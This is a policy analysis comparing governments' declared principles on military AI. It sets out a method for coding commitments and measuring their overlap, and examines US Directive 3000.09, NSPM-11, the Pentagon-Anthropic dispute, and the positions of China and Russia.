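# National Declarations on Military AI: Where They Agree and What Could Be Checked

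## What counts as a declared principle, and how can two be compared?

Since about 2020, governments and alliances have published lists of principles for how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense adopted five "ethical principles" that year. In 2021, Singapore's defence ministry published four principles and NATO published six, and the British defence ministry published five in 2022. In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which roughly 60 states had endorsed by late 2024. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares these lists and shows that most of them use much the same vocabulary, such as "responsible", "reliable" and "traceable". None of the lists is legally binding.

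A declared principle is a statement that a government or alliance has published about how it will or should develop or use military AI. What the document is called matters little. Most such texts are ordinary policies, and according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Nexus Between Responsible Military AI and International Law* (2023), states call them principles because they serve as guiding criteria.

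A commitment is a declared principle about what the declaring state itself will or will not do. Many declared principles are not commitments. For example, at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM, a series that also met in 2023 and 2026), states agreed that AI applications "should be ethical and human-centric". As Liivoja points out, they did not explain what that means, and it is hard to name anything a government would have to do differently because of it.

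### What military AI covers

Military AI includes more than weapons. The opening of REAIM's summit text, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), lists command and control, intelligence and surveillance, training, information management and logistics. Officials at regional meetings before that summit also named electronic warfare, cyber operations and predictive maintenance.

Most of the debate concerns two uses of military AI, autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human action. Diplomats call these lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. A simple example is a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives on it. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides. Israel's "Lavender" and "The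 Gospel" are well-known examples. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) observe in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* that the use of these systems in Gaza raised the question of how far AI influenced or even determined the choice of targets.

The difference matters for anyone reading declarations, because a government can make a strict promise about autonomous weapons and leave decision-support systems untouched.

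### The law in the background

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, come up constantly. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at lawful targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible steps, including in their choice of weapon, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. These rules apply whatever the technology, but they do not explicitly require any particular degree of human intervention in the operation of a weapon, which is one reason states keep writing principles on the point.

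In a legal review, a state checks before fielding a new weapon whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to conduct these reviews. They do not have to publish the results. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

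The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty that bans or limits particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014 and later moved to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

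### What each kind of document binds

Governments put declared principles into very different documents. The table ranks them by legal force, strongest at the top.

| Document | Whom it binds | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that joined it | The parties together; one state alone can only leave | Usually years to amend; leaving the CCW or Additional Protocol I takes at least a year from notice |
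| Statute | The government and others under its law | The legislature | Months to years |
| Internal directive | The ministry's own personnel | The minister or a deputy | Days, if they want to |
| Alliance strategy | Nobody in law; members expect one another to follow it | All members, by consensus | Months to years |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law | The endorsing states together; each can drop out alone | A government can drop out in a day |
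| UN submission | Nobody; it records a state's view | The government that sent it | At the next submission |
| Speech | Nobody, with rare exceptions | The speaker or a successor | At the next speech |

No treaty in force deals specifically with military AI, so treaties enter the comparison through general rules like the ones above. Statutes are also scarce, and the EU's AI Act, the most prominent AI law, does not cover defence. The strongest common form is therefore the internal directive. It does not bind states to one another, but an officer who ignores it disobeys an order. Britain's 2022 principles include the vague-sounding "human-centricity". A later internal directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, turns this into a duty by requiring staff to identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the impact on each group.

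Political declarations can lose a supporter quickly. The United States endorsed the REAIM text of 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States did not, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported. This reversal required no legislative vote or notice period. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary student study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, attributes it to the change of administration in Washington.

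UN submissions multiplied after the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 in December 2024. According to UNIDIR, the resolution gave states, organisations and others an opportunity to share their views on military AI. A submission is often the clearest account of a government's views, but the government is free to change those views the next year. The same principles can also appear in statements of different formal status. Liivoja traces Singapore's four principles to the defence minister's welcome address at a technology summit in October 2021. They reappear in a 2024 submission to the UN, where they look more official, but Singapore took on no new obligation by submitting them.

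A speech can legally bind a state, but only in narrow circumstances. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests, because its government had shown that it intended to be bound. No similar intention is apparent in the AI principles.

A document with little legal force may still repeat a binding rule. NATO's members, for example, declare that they will use AI in accordance with IHL, but a breach of IHL would be unlawful even without the declaration. Liivoja warns that lists of principles mix legal duties, means of meeting those duties, and good practice. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an AI system reached its output, may be useful for investigating a mishap even if no rule of international law strictly requires it. A comparison should therefore record the rank of the document separately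 from the legal status of its content.

### Earlier comparisons

Researchers have compared such texts for several years, using a different unit of comparison each time. In *Charting the way forward*, a report for the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, Marijan (2021) covered the 13 members of the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group of democracies, plus Germany, Spain and the EU. Marijan found convergence on reliability, accountability and respect for rights, but no single blueprint for responsible military AI. Much of the source material was civilian, such as Norway's AI strategy, which expressly excludes the defence sector. Marijan described China and Russia as rivals whom the group would eventually have to engage, but did not examine their positions in the same way.

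A wider UNIDIR study, *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (Anand and Deng, 2023), looked at 193 states and found 26 with an official set of AI principles. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had a set written for defence. The study listed 26 possible principles and recorded which states had adopted each, either under its own heading or within the explanation of another. Impartiality appeared in 25 of the 26 sets, human oversight in 19, compliance with law in 18, and redundancy (the ability to carry on when the AI fails) in two. These figures mostly describe civilian policy rather than military positions. The study left Russia out of the count because the Russian code of ethics excludes military use.

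Sweijs and Romansky, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, studied 13 international texts, seven of them military, rather than national ones. They sorted the contents into seven themes and scored how much attention each text gives each theme, based on share of words and amount of detail. International law scores "high" in the GGE's guiding principles, where four of eleven points concern it, and "low" in the Political Declaration, where one of ten does. They also assessed how readily states would adopt a norm on each theme and whether anyone could verify or enforce it. They rated compliance with international law as easy to adopt but hard to verify or enforce. The attention score is a rough measure of emphasis, and a government can write at length about reliability without committing to anything.

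Two UNIDIR reports are based on discussions instead of documents. In *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, Afina summarised five regional consultations from 2024 and identified six points of convergence, including compliance with international law and the role of humans in accountability. The five points of divergence included legal traditions, perceptions of risk and the desired end result. After a second round of meetings, Afina (2026) reported in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that convergence on international law and risk reduction had become clearer, and that there was a growing wish to move from principles to practice. Both reports are good evidence of shared worries but weaker evidence of what any one state has undertaken, since they mostly describe regions.

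Liivoja's comparison of seven sets of principles comes closest to addressing the question of obligation. Liivoja mainly warns that principles with the same label can differ in content. The remaining task is to go through the texts one commitment at a time and ask, for each pair of states, whether the same conduct would breach both states' commitments.

### Coding a sentence

Comparing documents starts with splitting each one into single commitments, each with one actor and one action. The next step is to record who does what, when, and with which qualifiers. A qualifier is a phrase that lets the state decide when a commitment applies. For example, the signatories at A Coruña undertook to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", in the wording that Dawn quoted.

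The next step is to compare the commitments in pairs. Two declarations overlap verbally if they use the same or equivalent words, and substantively if they would permit and forbid the same conduct in the same case. The only way to test for substantive overlap is to invent a case and apply both declarations to it. Often the texts are too vague for this to settle the question, and the right entry is then "unclear" rather than agreement.

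The last question is whether each commitment is checkable. A commitment is checkable if a breach would leave evidence that someone other than the state could obtain, such as a satellite image or a published budget.

This sentence from an imaginary State A contains two commitments: "Where appropriate, our armed forces will train every operator of an AI targeting system and will require a commander to approve each strike before launch."

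| | Training | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The armed forces | The armed forces |
| Does what | Train every operator of an AI targeting system | Require a commander to approve each strike |
| When | No time given | Before launch |
| Qualifier | "Where appropriate" | "Where appropriate", on the likeliest reading |
| Checkable? | Partly: outsiders could obtain course material or talk to former operators, but could hardly show that every operator attended | Hardly: the approval records stay inside the armed forces, and the qualifier excuses any gap in them |

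Now suppose that State B publishes the same sentence, and a commander sends thirty armed drones against a column of vehicles with one order. State A's forces need thirty approvals if they take "each strike" to mean each weapon, while State B's need only one if they take it to mean each mission. Launching the attack with one approval would then break State A's promise but keep State B's, so the two states have different obligations on this point despite the identical wording.

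Two principles can also share few words and forbid nearly the same thing. A State C might write that "no munition may leave its launcher without an officer's order". Setting aside the qualifier, this forbids nearly the same thing as State A's sentence.

### A simple measure of overlap

For a whole document, one number gives a first impression:

overlap = commitments shared by both documents ÷ all commitments found in either document

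The overlap between two documents can be measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of commitments they share divided by the total number of different commitments, counting each shared one once. If one document has ten commitments and another has six, and four are common to both, there are twelve different commitments and the overlap is 4/12, or about 0.33. A score of 0 means the documents have nothing in common, and 1 means their lists are identical. Calculating the index separately for wording and for substance helps identify documents that use similar language but commit to different things, since they would score high on wording and low on substance.

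The headings in Liivoja's table allow a rough trial, though they are much coarser than commitments. All five US headings have a counterpart among NATO's six, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. The United States and the United Kingdom share four of six headings, or 0.67.

The US–NATO figure also shows the measure's first weakness, which is that it does not distinguish an omission from a refusal. The two lists differ only on lawfulness, which NATO's members made a separate principle and the Pentagon did not. Yet Liivoja finds that the United States accepts the duty to comply with the law. The missing sixth is an accident of drafting, but in another pair of documents a deliberate refusal could produce the same figure.

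A coder who looks only at a principle's main clause will also miss its qualifiers. NATO's principles mention human rights law, but only "as applicable". A state that made the same pledge without those two words would have promised more, but the coder would count both pledges as one shared commitment.

Differences in meaning distort a verbal score the most. Depending on the text, "responsibility" concerns how far humans must be involved while a system is in use or who answers for the result afterwards, and several texts mix the two. What a principle applies to can also vary, even within one document. Liivoja lists seven terms for the regulated technology in the GGE's eleven guiding principles, from plain "weapon" to "weapons systems based on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

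The score also depends on how finely the coder divides each text into principles. Singapore treats robustness and safety as separate principles, while most other lists include them under reliability. Dividing the same texts more finely changes both the totals and the score, so the same rule has to apply to every document. Length also distorts the score. A declaration with five principles scores only 0.25 against a strategy with twenty, even if the strategy contains all five.

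Every commitment also counts equally, so a promise to hold training courses has the same weight as a promise never to let a machine choose a human target, and a line in a minister's speech has the same weight as an order that officers must obey.

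## What has the United States declared, and what still stands?

Most US declarations on military AI are internal orders of the Department of Defense, and in 2026 the president ordered a rewrite of the most important one. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the "Secretary of War" in newer documents is the secretary of defence.

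### The five principles of 2020

On 21 February 2020 the secretary of defence adopted five ethical principles for AI. The table shortens them from the wording in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

| Principle | What the department undertakes |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI |
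| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation |
| Reliable | Each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life |
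| Governable | AI does its intended job, its makers can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves |

In 2023, the department wrote the principles into Directive 3000.09 and told senior officials to check a weapon's AI against them before approving it. Some principles demand more than others. A weapon that nobody could switch off after it began to behave in unintended ways would clearly fail the "governable" principle. The "equitable" principle requires only "deliberate steps", so almost any effort would satisfy it.

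### How Directive 3000.09 works

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current public version in January 2023. The Department of Defense said it revised the directive partly for bureaucratic reasons, including its own requirement to reissue directives within certain periods. Breaking Defense reported that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The definition of an autonomous weapon system also barely changed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version covered weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person.

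The directive sets out how a weapon that picks and attacks targets without further human intervention can win approval. It does not require a human operator to always be in the loop, though officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official stated that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

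Whether a weapon needs this approval depends first on who selects the target. If an operator has chosen an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A tank model does not count as a specific target group. So a missile fired at twelve tanks that an officer has picked out on a screen is semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to search a valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous. A missile intended for both uses needs the review.

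Some autonomous weapons are exempt too:

- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only objects;
- weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations, under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming them.

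A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is a typical example of the first exemption. These weapons still go through the ordinary procurement checks.

The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, it therefore excludes a program that analyses intelligence and proposes targets to a commander, however heavily the commander relies on the program.

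Every other autonomous weapon needs approval twice, and all three of the named officials have to agree each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
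| Human role | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Tests have demonstrated this with the actual controls, doctrine and training |
| Keeping within limits | The weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator | Staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
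| Testing | Plans are in place | Testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For a major programme, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when full engineering work begins. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, so a prototype needs approval for fielding if troops take it on operations, but not if they only use it in an exercise. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

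The reviewers also check that the design minimises failures. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the reviewers have to decide which levels are acceptable.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the two approvals. The separate requirements for testing, legal review and a design that allows human judgment still apply. But the waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require anyone to announce a waiver.

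Outsiders can read the review procedure in detail but know almost nothing about how it has been used. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through the review or would be.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. It is mainly an order to move faster, and calls for an "AI-first" force across all parts of the military. It also adds a requirement that vendors allow the military "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The association, a Washington research and advocacy group, adds that the strategy implied a reassessment of the department's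 earlier restraints.

The "lawful" standard is fairly easy to meet because international humanitarian law (IHL) specifies little about human involvement. An officer could skip the approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires without making the weapon's use illegal under IHL.

The new policy soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted "full, unrestricted access" to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the military but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

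The government argued that a private supplier should not be able to restrict a lawful military operation. The official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's two limits. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a security danger. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's actions in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a prominent US technology firm.

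The courts have since ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both rulings concern the government's treatment of a supplier and do not settle how much autonomy a weapon may have.

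Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes somewhat further than the evidence. A government can refuse to give a supplier a veto and still keep its own limits, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. But the dispute does show that the Pentagon prefers limits it can change on its own. It can revise or waive its own directive whenever it likes, but it would have needed Anthropic's consent to change a limit in the contract.

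Anthropic's two limits did not cover decision-support systems either. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. Military use of such systems came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither the refused contract terms nor Directive 3000.09 would have required special approval for a tool that only suggests targets.

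### NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It has four "pillars":

- **Adoption.** Agencies must speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".
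- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may customise or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- **Assurance.** They must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it operates in accordance with law and policy. No company may be able to block or disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
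- **Accountability.** They must not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The assurance pillar turns the government's position in the Anthropic dispute into a general rule. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the four pillars. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. These limits on exceptions are stricter than the waiver clause in Directive 3000.09.

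The memorandum defines its four technical terms as follows:

| Term | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives |
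| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action "as needed" |

Some of the new pillars resemble the 2020 principles, but the similar wording can mislead. In 2020, "reliable" required explicit, well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. The new definition covers only how well the system performs, though the memorandum requires testing in a separate sentence. "Controllable" is close to "governable" but omits the explicit ability to deactivate a system and is qualified by "as needed". The new pillar on bias forbids ideological bias, whereas the 2020 list dealt with unintended bias of any kind. None of the pillars requires staff to understand how a system was built, as the 2020 principle "traceable" does. However, robustness outside intended conditions is a more demanding standard than anything in the five principles.

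NSPM-11 also "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. President Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The guidance included a framework listing AI uses forbidden to national security agencies. Trump ordered a new governance policy for national security systems and a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues," both within 90 days. Because the annex is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it tightens or loosens the public rules.

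The memorandum is a presidential order, so it binds the agencies, but it expressly creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy organisation EPIC dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum does contain prohibitions, but the one on surveillance covers only "unauthorized or unlawful" activities and so adds little to existing law.

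### The overdue update of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had released nothing by late September, and there was still no sign of a published update in early December. The review procedure in the 2023 version therefore still applies, unless the department has replaced that version without publishing the new one.

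*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, with a review every year. Even a published update may therefore not last long.

Trump's instructions say the update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it must also fit a policy of removing barriers to rapid deployment. A week after the memorandum, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, and that an adversary might trigger such an incident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. A host country could then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that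 he was less worried about the possible changes because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. The think tank CSIS wants the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system to include the whole "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) when software runs that sequence. That could bring some decision-support systems under the review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over rewriting them completely.

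Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organisation to field these weapons in large numbers, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. The 2023 directive applies to every part of the department, so the new command would also have to submit its autonomous weapons for review, unless the update exempts it.

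Congress could make the procedure harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require systems to keep records of how they select targets, allow operators to intervene or take manual control, and report failures and near misses to a central repository. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking performance, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft is not binding unless both houses pass it and the president signs it.

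### The state of US commitments in December 2026

| Commitment | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the law of war and review the legality of new weapons | In force | The law of war binds the United States anyway, and other Pentagon directives also require the reviews |
| Adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | In force | NSPM-11 |
| Do not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance | In force | NSPM-11 |
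| Obtain senior approval for autonomous weapons before development and before fielding | In force, under revision | The 2023 directive applies until the Pentagon replaces it |
| Design weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | In force, under revision | Same directive |
| Apply the five principles of 2020 to AI in weapons | In force, under revision | Same directive |
| Apply the five principles to other military AI | Unclear | The January strategy implied a reassessment of earlier restraints |
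| Follow National Security Memorandum 25 and its guidance | Withdrawn | NSPM-11 rescinded both |
| Follow any limits in the classified annex to NSPM-11 | Unclear | The contents are secret |
| Follow the Political Declaration of 2023 | Unclear | The United States launched it, but the present government declined to sign the REAIM principles of 2026 |

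## What have China and Russia declared?

The main US texts are orders to American officials. Almost everything China and Russia have published on military AI is diplomacy addressed to other governments, and neither has published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. The subject of each sentence therefore matters, because advice to "countries" in general does not commit any particular country.

### China's position paper of 2021

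On 13 December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the CCW. Disarmament ambassador Li Song described it as China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). The English version, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021), has eight points, nearly all about what "countries" need to do.

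| Area | What China asks of countries |
|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly, do not seek "absolute military advantage", and avoid miscalculation and escalation |
| Military policy | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony |
| Law and ethics | Make sure new weapons comply with IHL, try to reduce collateral casualties, prevent misuse, and observe national or regional ethical norms |
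| Technological security | Keep the relevant weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and restrict the military use of AI data |
| Research and development | Show more self-restraint in research, keep humans ultimately responsible, and train operators |
| Risk management | Regulate military AI by tier and category, avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences, and limit proliferation |
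| Rule-making | Work towards a "universal international regime" through open, multilateral talks |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries with governance, and do not stretch the idea of national security or put up barriers to technology |

The point about human control is the easiest to apply to a real weapon. A drone that nobody can stop after launch seems to conflict with it, although China asks only that "efforts must be made" to ensure that people can stop the weapon. The request not to seek absolute advantage depends on motive, and any government can say that it wants only an adequate defence. China's paper allows for this answer by accepting that countries will develop "advanced weapon systems".

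In its own statements, China mostly objects to what others might do. It opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty, which seems to be a complaint about export controls.

In July 2022, China followed up with a CCW working paper that gives five criteria for unacceptable autonomous weapons (China, 2022). The paper also encourages all countries to implement the Global Security Initiative, President Xi Jinping's general programme for international security.

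### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 white paper

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mostly about AI in general. In the one sentence on armed forces, the ministry asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. A month later, a defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, repeated the phrase at a news conference, also addressing it to all countries, as Jiang (2023) reported for China Daily in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*.

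China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position at more length in April 2025, in a submission for the UN Secretary-General's report on military AI. The submission, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), makes five recommendations under familiar headings such as prudence, "AI for Good" and multilateralism. It then proposes clearer guidelines, better governance and more international cooperation.

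This later text omits several of the more demanding requests of 2021. China does not repeat its requests that countries make sure people can suspend a weapon at any time, restrain their research and restrict the military use of AI data, or its warning against premature use. These omissions are not a withdrawal, because China refers approvingly to the 2021 paper in the same submission.

China has also added that military AI should respect human dignity and human rights, and it now proposes a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. It says countries should improve their own laws "based on their national conditions", which lets each government decide what counts as an improvement.

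In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. According to *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*, an analysis by the University of Padua Human Rights Centre, it has a new chapter on "leading international security governance in emerging fields", which covers AI alongside outer space, cyberspace and technology control. Including AI in a white paper from the State Council, China's cabinet, gives the subject more political weight than a text from one ministry would, but the paper is written for foreign readers. In the preface the government promises to present its "policies and practices" on arms control, but only its "position" on AI and the other emerging fields. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, sees the white paper as an attempt to shape international norms, with Beijing embracing transparency only selectively.

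### What China says it will do itself

China's clearest statement about its own conduct came at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, where Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led its delegation. According to the ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China "will advance military intelligentization", will not engage in an AI arms race with other countries and will "maintain policy transparency". Intelligentization is the Chinese military's term for building AI into all parts of its forces.

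At the 2024 summit, the Chinese delegate asked all countries to prevent an arms race, the Global Times reported. In 2026, China made its own promise on the subject. The table lists the other requests beside what China has said about itself.

| Subject | What China asks of all states | What China says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Prevent one | Not engage in one |
| Building up military AI | Do not seek absolute advantage | Advance intelligentization in line with global trends and "objective national security needs" |
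| Transparency | Hold dialogues and exchanges | Maintain "policy transparency" |
| Human control | Keep the relevant weapons under human control | No separate promise |
| IHL | Comply | No separate promise, though its treaties bind it anyway |
| Domestic rules | Establish and improve them | "Strengthening AI governance" is among the recommendations for the next five-year plan |

The middle column arguably covers China as well. China addresses its requests to major countries in particular and called itself "a major artificial intelligence power" at the summit, so other governments can fairly hold it to its own advice. But the advice contains no information about what the Chinese armed forces have changed or will change. The only other notable pledge, in a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, concerns nuclear weapons.

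The two restraints that China did promise are loose. If China doubled its fleet of AI-guided drones after the United States had doubled its own, the United States might call this an arms race, while China could point to its security needs. The promise of transparency covers only policy, so China could meet it by publishing another white paper while keeping every drone secret.

China did not sign the summit's principles. Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, whom Geopolitechs cites, attributes this to doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and a fear that the rules would lock in a Western lead. Jin also writes that China is catching up quickly and wants room to develop and deploy its own systems. These reasons come from a journalist, not the government. The first is a little odd, because Chinese diplomats use "responsible" just as loosely.

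### What binds the Chinese armed forces

None of these Chinese texts is a military order. The foreign ministry's arms control department lists the AI papers among its "positions", on a page titled *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The People's Liberation Army may well have internal rules on AI, but outsiders cannot read them.

IHL binds China, which must review the legality of new weapons as a party to Additional Protocol I. In line with this duty, it asked countries in 2021 to make sure new weapons comply with IHL. But China does not say in these papers who carries out its own reviews, at what stage, or who can stop a weapon that fails. The officials named in connection with the texts are diplomats and a spokesman. For the United States, a reader can at least look up which offices must approve an autonomous weapon.

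A smaller difficulty is that English translations of the slogan vary. The foreign ministry uses "people-centered approach" in English, while Geopolitechs translates the slogan as "human-centered military artificial intelligence" but uses "people-centered" elsewhere in the same account. Both terms probably translate *yi ren wei ben*, a stock Chinese political phrase meaning roughly "putting people first". "Human-centered" sounds like the REAIM texts and may suggest that a human makes the decisions, while "people-centered" is closer to a claim about whose welfare counts. China's 2025 submission includes both ideas, mentioning human control and human dignity under the same heading.

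### Russia's unpublished concept of 2022

In 2022 Russia adopted a "concept" for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI, but hardly anyone outside the government knows what is in it. Russia's 2025 submission to the UN gives the document's title but quotes nothing from the text. *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes on the website Knowt, states that Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, approved the concept and that it is not public. Such notes are a weak source, though Russia's silence about the contents is consistent with the claim that the concept is not public.

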